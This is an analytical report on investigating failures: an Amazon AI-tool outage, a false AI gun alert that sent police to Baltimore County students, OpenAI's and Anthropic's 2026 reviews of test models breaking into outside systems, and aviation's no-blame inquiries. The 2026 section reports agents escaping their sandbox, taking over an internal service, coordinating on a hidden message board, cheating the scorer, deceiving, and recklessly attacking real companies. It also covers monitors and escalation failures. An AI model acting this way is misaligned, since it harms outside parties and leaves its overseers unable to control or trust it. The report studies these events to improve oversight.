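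Amazon's claim that the outage was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own description. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the old wiki page was a contextual factor, and the tool's conclusion from it was an error of understanding. The engineer then acted on that conclusion. Amazon could fairly reply that an engineer reading the same page might have made the same mistake, though an engineer who opens a page can often see its age, whereas a tool may turn it into advice that sounds current. An investigator should find out whether the tool showed its source and the date of the last edit.

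Outdated pages are common. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* describes the frustration of finding four diagrams of a system on an internal wiki, none of them current. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. If that means correcting one page, the tool can still draw on any others that are outdated. Amazon did look past the engineer in one respect. It said its systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have", which gives engineers a system problem to fix.

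Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts that Amazon managers met to discuss a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that a document for the meeting first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone deleted the reference before the meeting. If only one incident involved AI, as Amazon maintains, the deletion may have corrected a mistake, but it may also have removed an uncomfortable finding. An investigator would ask who made the change and on what evidence.

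The draft is awkward for management in either case. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the briefing note listed generative AI tools "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Less than four months earlier, Dave Treadwell, who led the meeting, had signed the memo recommending Kiro to Amazon's developers.

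Reports of what Amazon did next conflict. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Amazon denied this, and Amazon wrote in its own post that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Yet *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, in Canadian Occupational Safety, cites internal documents describing such a reset for about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV adds that engineers on those systems must have two people review each change.

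Both can be true if the reset applies to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Amazon would then have no special rule for AI, but an engineer who used AI on a critical system would still need more approvals than before. That rule would fit the evidence better than one for AI-written code alone, which would have missed both reported causes. In the wiki incident, a person made the change on a tool's advice. On 5 March, somebody skipped an existing approval process, so requiring a second reviewer will help only if the software blocks changes that haven't had that review. The reset reportedly includes automated checks, but it is unclear from the reports whether an engineer in a hurry can override them.

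## The false gun alert at a Baltimore County school, October 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers drew their guns on four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice, and an AI weapon-detection camera system had flagged the object in his hand. Officers searched him and found a crisp packet. School and police staff had looked at the image, decided there was no threat and cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

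After the Kiro outage, Amazon required a second person to check changes to its live systems. Kenwood had that kind of check, and the reviewers made the correct decision. An investigator therefore has to explain why that decision made no difference to the students.

### The chain of messages

The school's system, Gun Detect, comes from Omnilert, a Virginia company. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Omnilert's monitoring staff review any detection above a set threshold before it goes to the school district.

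Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, describes the next steps. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody is supposed to do anything more. Other administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

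The joint statement includes a timeline. The students' lawsuit, filed in November 2026, adds details that no court has yet tested. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) summarises the 31-page complaint. Both accounts mention the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school.

| Time | School system and police | Students' allegations |
|---|---|---|
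| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert | The software puts the probability of a gun at 90%; Omnilert's staff miss the error and forward the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official review the alert and cancel it | Three officials recognise the mistake and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer | The principal sends the officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert is still active |
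| After 7:17 | The officer calls the local precinct, because school hours are over | The officer forwards the screenshot to the police |
| 7:21 | | Six police cars have surrounded the students |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | |

The two accounts differ by a couple of minutes on when the police arrived, but they agree on who cancelled the alert and who revived it.

According to the joint statement, the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description omits that an AI system had raised the alarm and that people had since withdrawn it. The students allege that after the search one officer told them "AI is not the best" and another muttered "stupid AI cameras", so some officers evidently knew the source by then. It is unclear whether they knew when they drew their guns, but the recording of the officer's call to the precinct and the dispatcher's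 messages to the patrol cars would probably show this.

Others in the police department knew more than the officers it sent. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the official review, ten of the 15 people who received the alert belonged to the department, and one of the three who cancelled it worked with the department.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education opened that review after complaints that the district was using "an ineffective and inefficient artificial intelligence" and that the software targeted students of colour. The office sent its findings to the district's superintendent in November 2025.

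The inspector general found that the software had reacted to more than the crisp packet. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out at an angle slightly beyond his fingers, and the position of his hand made it look like a gun. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed.

The office also found that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if a dark object is harder to make out against dark skin. Comparing false alerts across groups of students would be better evidence. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part.

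The inspector general's findings are more sympathetic to the principal than the lawsuit is. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that anyone who did this on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed that text only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and hearing from police that officers had cleared the school grounds.

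Investigators could not establish whether the principal had learned what to do. District staff told them that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but supplied no attendance logs. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given nobody individual training.

The district had delegated the decision on each alert to its safety department. The principal received a copy for information only and had no authority to validate the alert, but could still bring armed officers to the school. Matthews reports that investigators found weaknesses in the procedures that let cancelled alerts reach the police as possible live threats.

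The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should view alerts in Omnilert's app and stop relying on text messages, so that everyone sees the same thing.
- Senior district staff and the police should train on the alert procedures twice a year.

The recommendations extend well beyond the principal but not to the police dispatcher, possibly because of the office's legal remit. The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a 16-person office that examines schools, education agencies and the companies that do business with them, mainly for fraud, waste and mismanagement. The office can subpoena witnesses, but a county police department's handling of calls is not part of the education system. An investigator's remit can also act as a stop rule, and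 here it ended close to the point where the cancellation was lost.

### Whether the system worked as intended

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said its system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, agreed that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert to administrators and safety officers, who then checked it. According to Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*, the police held that officers responded proportionally to the information they had.

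All three statements can be true because each covers a different part of the process. Omnilert's detector passed a possible threat to people for review, as it is sold to do. The district's reviewers correctly cancelled the alert in two minutes. Officers who hear that someone at a school has a weapon will approach differently from officers who hear that a camera may have misread a crisp packet. But none of the statements describes the step between the reviewers' decision and the precinct, where the failure occurred. The school system and the police did concede that people had handled the cancelled alert badly.

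An investigator can still explain the failure in three ways, and each leads to a different remedy.

### The principal's mistake

District procedure expects administrators who are worried about an alert to speak to the central safety staff. The principal went to the school resource officer 11 minutes after the alert was cancelled. The students allege that the principal did not check whether the alert was still active, but the principal told the inspector general about an attempt to reach safety staff. Phone records could show whether the principal called the safety office first and got no answer, which would have been an attempt to follow the procedure.

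The substitution test is whether another principal with the same phone would have done the same, and the finding about the enlarged image suggests that some would have. The district could check by sending principals a practice alert and cancelling it two minutes later. Davis asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white, a harder question that the inspector general's finding about the software does not resolve.

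The complaint also reproduces a text in which the principal told colleagues that the resource officer "had patrol car roll through" and that the object was a bag of chips, followed by four laughing emojis. The text could reflect callousness, or the principal may not yet have known that officers had drawn guns. The principal wrote it afterwards, so it does little to explain the call.

If the principal's mistake explains the incident, the remedy is training. By late November, the district had retrained all administrators and its police partners, and the police had agreed to remind resource officers about after-hours procedures. But without attendance logs for training held before the incident, nobody can tell whether the new sessions gave people training they had missed or repeated training that had already failed.

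### The detector's mistake

According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. The students claim that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false. The inspector general's figures don't establish that, because some of the alerts that required no call involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, as Matthews points out.

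Out of 10,000 objects that the software flags, about 400 reach the district and fewer than four require the police. If the principal's phone displayed "90%", as alleged, that figure was very misleading about how likely an alert was to need an armed response.

Better software would reduce these false alerts, but the district would still depend on people to cancel the rest. If Omnilert halved the false alerts that reach the district without missing any more real guns, the share of alerts requiring the police would rise from under 1% to only about 2%. If it halved them just by raising the detection threshold, it would probably miss more guns. Omnilert already faces a lawsuit over a missed gun at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante in January 2025. Its software was running but raised no alert before the shooting. According to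 SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, Omnilert has claimed that the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. If so, a lower threshold might not have helped, but the case shows why a school would hesitate to make its detector less sensitive.

The district kept the system, under a three-year, $2.6 million contract that runs until 2027. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, where they moved students and searched the building without finding a weapon. If the safety staff had validated that alert, the official procedure resulted in police searching a school with no gun.

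### A cancellation with no hold on dispatch

To stop a machine's error from doing harm, a reviewer has to notice the error and be able to stop what it has set in motion. The Kenwood reviewers could notice the error, but the cancel button let them stop only part of the response. It closed the official route, in which the safety department calls the police. It did not remove the image from other people's phones, and nothing in the official timeline suggests that it alerted the precinct. For everyone outside the safety department, the cancellation was another text message, which worked only if they read it. Similarly, an on-call engineer at a company such as OpenAI may recognise a warning but still needs the authority and the means to halt a running model.

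Forwarding the alert made matters worse. Omnilert's app can show that someone has cancelled an alert, but a screenshot doesn't update. If the students' account is right, the resource officer and the precinct both received an image that would not show any later correction.

The plaintiffs' lawyers propose remedies aimed at this gap. *Omnilert*, a web page about the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. It also recommends that the designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

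Some invented figures show how these remedies compare with the others. Suppose that 3,000 cancelled alerts each go to 12 people besides the reviewers, and that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and contacting the police. Those 36,000 chances for a mistake would produce an average of 3.6 needless calls. Retraining that halved each person's error rate would cut the average to 1.8, and so would halving the number of recipients. A dispatch check that caught 95% of cancelled alerts would cut it to about 0.2, even if nobody on the distribution list became more careful.

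In a real shooting, people may die if a dispatcher looks up the alert before sending police. Reviewers may also be wrong to cancel an alert, and a rule that nobody may call the police after a cancellation would be reckless if a principal could see a gun through the window. The dispatcher could send a car at once and look up the alert while the car is on the way. At Kenwood, that would have left up to six minutes to tell the officers that three people had examined the image and found no threat. The officers might still have come, but they would have had much less reason to draw their guns.

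None of the changes the district and the police announced in October and November 2025 connected alert cancellations to dispatch. The district promised to adopt the inspector general's recommendations, and sending alerts to fewer people in a single app should make a repeat less likely. But a principal who misses the notice in the app could still set off the same response with one call.

The lawsuit may go further. It tests whether a company that sells AI gun detection is liable for false alarms (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). The students are also suing the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.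 The complaint is a one-sided account of the evening because the plaintiffs have to prove fault. But a court can demand the precinct's records, which could show what the dispatcher knew at 7:17.

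## OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviews of models that broke into outside systems, 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, a security alert had led OpenAI's on-call staff to a test of the same kind. The responders traced the alert correctly, but the on-call staff then advised that nothing needed to be stopped, and the test continued. This differed from the case at Kenwood High School, where the reviewers judged an alert correctly but could not get others to follow their decision.

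At the end of July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had also got into outside systems during tests. Both companies later published long reviews. As in the earlier cases, an investigator could stop at the staff who let a warning pass. Here, an investigator could just as easily stop at the models, because their behaviour was alarming enough to seem like a complete explanation.

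### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that includes enough dates to reconstruct much of what people knew and when they knew it. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran many agents at once, each a copy of a model working on one task, and intended them to work separately.

| Date (2026) | Warning or event | What people at OpenAI knew and did |
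|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training use an improvised message board, and some reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal software service | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, and take it offline; the leaders in charge do not know about the message board |
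| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 to 20 July | A security tool raises another alert | Responders stop the evaluations and find that OpenAI's models were probably the intruders |

By 27 June, the responders knew that the suspicious activity came from OpenAI's own test, and that the agents were leaving one another messages and using an internal service to get into the network. OpenAI does not say whether the responders had heard about the May observation. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the service on 26 June, but OpenAI mentions that discovery only in its account of 5 July. If the responders had not yet discovered this, they may have thought the activity was an expected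 result of a hacking test.

OpenAI gives no reason for the decision to carry on, writing only that on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". "Advised" may mean that somebody else, such as a researcher or manager, made the final decision, or OpenAI may have used the word loosely for staff who could have stopped the run themselves. An investigator would need to know which, because somebody who can only advise is a much weaker safeguard than somebody who can stop the run. OpenAI did have some means of stopping a run, since it halted the active ExploitGym evaluations on 20 July, shortly after investigating an alert.

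The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, and the outage began a week later, on Independence Day. An investigator would ask how many people were on duty and whether they could reach anyone who understood the models. But weekend staffing can't be the whole explanation, because the 19 July alert came on a Sunday and led to a much stronger response.

By 5 July, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board, but according to OpenAI, its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. It is unclear from that phrase where the information stopped. The June responders may never have written it down, or they may have filed a report that nobody opened the following week.

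The leaders' ignorance affected the repair. Staff removed the shared credentials the agents had used, blocked the flaws the agents had found, and reported one flaw to the service's supplier. These measures made sense against an outside intruder, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, and by the next day agents had made another. Anyone who had known about the first board would have had reason to look for a second. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what they checked beforehand.

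In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, uses "should have" instead. "Could have" describes a missed opportunity, whereas "should have" implies that somebody fell below a standard, and hindsight bias will push most readers towards the second reading. Whether that implication is fair depends on what instructions the on-call staff had in June. By the substitution test, if most trained responders would have read the alert the same way, the fault lies mainly in the instructions. The test is now hard to run because almost everyone qualified to take part has heard the outcome.

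### Remedies and the gaps they imply

OpenAI's plans point to some of the problems that its account of the warnings leaves out. It promises to clarify who can stop a run, which implies that this was not clear enough before. OpenAI does not say which lapse each remedy addresses, so the gaps in this table are inferences.

| Likely gap | Remedy | Progress by late August |
|---|---|---|
| The May observation led to no wider response | A protocol for passing on worrying behaviour, whether a monitor or an employee notices it | Planned |
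| Staff had no clear threshold for raising the alarm | Escalation triggers that assign each kind of behaviour a severity level and a response | In development |
| The leaders in July lacked information that others had | A clearer list of the teams that must take part in a response | Planned |
| Nobody had clear authority to stop the run or approve the restart | Decision rights for pausing, ending, isolating and restoring | Planned |
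| The run continued after a genuine alert | Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In place |
| Stopping a run depends on somebody answering | Automatic termination if nobody responds | In development |

The 30-minute rule is the most concrete of these because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing a run wastes $100,000 and a break-in at another company costs $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.5%, but nobody on call can tell a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk. Pausing also affects the responder's colleagues immediately, while a break-in harms strangers. When pausing is the default, the responder doesn't have to weigh these harms.

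The rule might still have failed on 27 June. It depends on whether an alert is a false positive, and the responders that day quickly traced the activity to an innocent-looking source, OpenAI's own evaluation. A responder looking for an outside attacker may count that as a false alarm and let the run continue. The rule will work only if the escalation triggers clearly define an agent breaking out of its own test as a true positive.

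The rule also still depends on people, since OpenAI only expects responders to pause the work when a problem is unresolved. CyberScoop, in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, incorrectly reported that the pause would be automatic. The automatic version, which would end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, is the stronger corrective action, but OpenAI was still building it in August.

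OpenAI also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The monitoring had not covered the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation. Uber's engineers also knew what had happened when they simulated the Tempe crash with new software. In any case, an alert did reach OpenAI's staff on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and the test continued.

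### Missed warnings and misaligned models

Some press coverage focused on what people had overlooked. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and said it had failed to alert the researchers running the test. A reader could easily conclude from these articles that human error explains the breach, although neither uses the words "human error" or singles out an employee.

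Forlini's criticism needs a qualification, because OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June. OpenAI does not say whether the responders passed the alert on to the researchers. If they did not, a rule about whom to tell would have helped more than better monitors.

OpenAI focuses first on the models and the defences around them. In CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI sees a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. On alignment, OpenAI found that agents cheated, kept working on seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. On security, agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and their environment lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI also names weak escalation of early warnings as a contributing factor.

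These accounts are compatible. The models' conduct and the weak defences explain how an intrusion became possible, and the missed warnings explain why nobody prevented it. But OpenAI examined the missed warnings in far less detail than the models' conduct and the defences. Its 37-page report has one sentence on the decision of 27 June.

OpenAI neither names nor blames any employee, but its account of the warnings lacks the detail of a good blameless postmortem. The account does not mention workload, deadlines or whether staff felt free to interrupt a colleague's test. Readers therefore learn very little about how staff reasoned or about OpenAI's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how people handle risk. Jackson and Ford (2026) make a related complaint in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the published findings leave open how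 the attack was allowed to happen.

There may be good reasons for some of this. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, and staff may speak more freely to an internal review than to the public. Fifteen state attorneys general had also asked the company for more details, CyberScoop reports, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena two days before the report came out. A frank account of why staff let the run continue could become evidence against them or their employer. Even so, other AI companies that want to train their own on-call staff need that account most.

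### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, as Platformer points out. It also invited outsiders to study the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work.

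They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test would score them in order to fool the scorer. This corrected the common explanation that the agents broke in to steal the answers.

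The investigators could not have explained the decision of 27 June, however, because the questions they had agreed on with OpenAI were about the agents and left out the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI also limited the period under review to 26 June to 13 July. (Forlini gives 7 to 13 July, the dates of nearly all the transcripts the investigators read.) The May observation came before that period and OpenAI's discovery came after it. The alert of 27 June fell within it, but the questions covered what the agents did that day, not what the staff decided.

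The investigators' first set of evidence was also skewed. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way show a lot about the break-in and much less about what else the agents were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of the incident had "shifted greatly". Until then, they had thought the name of a leading agent referred to a phase of a project. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit, and if it had kept to that plan, the team would have published a less accurate account.

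Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading because three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, when many ran to millions of words or word fragments. This OpenAI model had taken part in the attack, though it powered only about 5% of the agents involved. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it played down clearly deceptive behavior. The investigators checked what they could and acknowledged that they had probably missed other errors. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

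The investigators took no payment, apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported few such removals. They also disclosed that some of their drafting and editing choices were influenced by concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. An independent accident board such as the NTSB has less reason to worry about whether companies will invite it. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with bringing the researchers in, but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw".

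### Anthropic's change of explanation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test in each case. According to the instructions Claude received, it had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. TechSpot attributes this to a misunderstanding involving Anthropic. At that stage, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed that the real targets they attacked were part of the exercise.

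In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had based it on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and now regretted drawing such strong conclusions from that alone. The new assessment identifies two faults in the models' conduct: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when somebody could get hurt.

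Anthropic reached this view partly by resampling. Its researchers returned to a chosen point in a transcript, changed the evidence in front of the model, ran it again from there and compared what it did. This is close to repeating an incident many times under different conditions, which investigators could not do with Rafaela Vasquez's drive down Mill Avenue to test the effect of a second operator in the car. The results help to separate the effect of the misconfiguration from the effect of the model.

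| Condition changed | Result |
|---|---|
| No internet connection, as intended | Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred |
| Clearer signs to Claude Mythos 5 that the internet was real | Little change in behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Signs to Claude Opus 4.7 that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead significantly less often |
| Newer models in a simulated version of the test | Severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5 |

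A single label for all the incidents would also hide differences between the models. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed, without checking, that attacking it was allowed. A clearer instruction would probably have helped, since none of the prompts listed which systems the model could attack. Mythos 5 was much less sensitive to what researchers told it. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped when it concluded that its surroundings were real. An investigator who read only the original transcript would have overrated its judgement, because the model usually carried on with the attack when researchers reran it from earlier points.

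Anthropic acknowledges that simulated tests may not predict how models behave on the real internet. Its ratings of how worrying each transcript was are subjective, and it is assessing its own products. But the revision made its models look worse than the July account did, which counts against the suspicion that it chose the more comfortable explanation.

In July, Anthropic's first analysts mistakenly accepted a model's account of its own beliefs. When researchers tested one of the company's automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was occurring. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it analysed transcripts for Wijk and colleagues. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but investigators should check it, as they would a witness statement, against what the model did and what it does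 when the evidence changes.

### Stopping at the model

After incidents like these, investigators can stop at a finding of "biased reasoning", just as they stopped at "reviewer error" in the invented hospital. Both findings describe something real and have an obvious remedy in more training.

Anthropic's September assessment deliberately covers only the models' conduct. The company's statement of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), addresses the rest and calls the incidents a failure of operational security as well as of alignment. The September assessment alone does not explain who was responsible for checking that Irregular's environment was offline, whether anyone tried to reach the internet from inside it before the tests began, or why nobody noticed during the runs, each of which involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic did not find a fourth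 incident, from January 2026, until August. These lapses would have been harmless if the models had behaved perfectly, but they would have remained in place when the next model was tested.

People had also created some of the causes of OpenAI's incident before any agent misbehaved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Some of these tasks were probably impossible, which left the agents stuck on them no honest way to succeed. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting around their restrictions. An investigator who writes "the model cheated" should also ask who set an impossible task and who rewarded cheating.

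The best argument for concentrating on the model is that other defences will sometimes fail. Anthropic argues that Claude should behave well when they do, and a reckless model may cause harm where nobody has thought to build a barrier. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes nearly the opposite view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calling OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", in which long-established security practice still decides the outcome.

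For preventing a repeat of these particular incidents, McKerchar is right. Disconnecting a test from the internet works however the model behaves, whereas retraining a model depends on its behaving differently, much as a refresher course does with a pharmacist. Retraining a model does have two advantages over retraining a person, since it changes every copy at once and the developer can measure the result over many runs. Anthropic's newer models show the benefit, with severely harmful actions falling from about 80% to 30% of simulated runs. But the four incidents involved seven runs. If each of seven similar runs had a 30% chance of a severely harmful action, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

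1 − 0.7^7 ≈ 0.92.

The developer would also need to know what to retrain. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It saw examples during training, but they did not become more common over time. More training aimed at good conduct reduced the problem on a separate test, which is encouraging but doesn't explain the cause. Until somebody can explain it, nobody can guarantee a better-behaved model, even if an inquiry recommends only that.

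Investigating only the containment failure would also be a mistake, because it would miss that the model will attack a real company when a connection is left open by accident. The July explanation nearly hid this. Anthropic needed both inquiries, and readers need both documents to see how the open connection and the model's conduct combined.

### Access on the company's terms

The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. Anthropic has since offered METR more generous terms than OpenAI did. METR and Anthropic signed an agreement for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR does not appear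 to have published its findings yet.

While assembling transcripts to hand over to METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their first search had missed, which included the January incident. Without that preparation, Anthropic might not have added it to the three incidents it had already reported. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

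The terms of METR's other work at Anthropic have varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a document Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

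METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not the incidents. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Although METR's evaluators saw far more than before, readers could check only a small part of it.

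SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges thinks an auditor with ties that close would have to step aside. This does not show that any particular METR finding is wrong, and few people outside the companies know enough about frontier models to replace METR. But Anthropic's published standard of independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially, does not cover friendship or the fear of losing access. Wijk and colleagues have described how that fear can affect a report.

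Access to employees may matter more than any of these terms. The outside reviewers at OpenAI could talk to nine researchers, but their remit did not include asking why the run of 27 June continued. At Anthropic, METR can ask the people who commissioned the tests how they knew that Irregular's environment was offline.

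## Aviation's protected reporting and no-blame investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic decided whether outsiders could investigate their models' break-ins, and on what terms. After a crash in the United States, an airline has no such choice, because the law puts the NTSB in charge of the investigation. A second aviation institution collects reports from people who made a mistake or noticed a hazard before anyone was hurt. People call both institutions blame-free, but they handle different events under different rules. A collision near Washington in January 2025 is a hard test of both, because pilots and controllers had been reporting the danger for years.

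### Investigation without liability

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets the standards for investigating accidents. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Police, courts and employers can still assign blame or liability in separate proceedings.

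The country where the aircraft crashed normally runs the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, and the country that oversees its operator, may each send a representative. These representatives can bring advisers from the manufacturer or airline.

The NTSB has a similar arrangement, called the party system, in which it invites companies and other organisations to join an investigation. It investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and could not employ an expert on every engine and autopilot. The parties help establish the facts, but the NTSB alone decides the probable cause, and its rules bar lawyers and insurers' representatives from the teams.

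The weakness is that parties have a stake in the findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, was deeply involved in the Washington crash. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress that the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over information, even after agreeing to do so (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026). Her testimony reproduces the full analysis from the NTSB's report. At the public hearing, the NTSB had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because it feared the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

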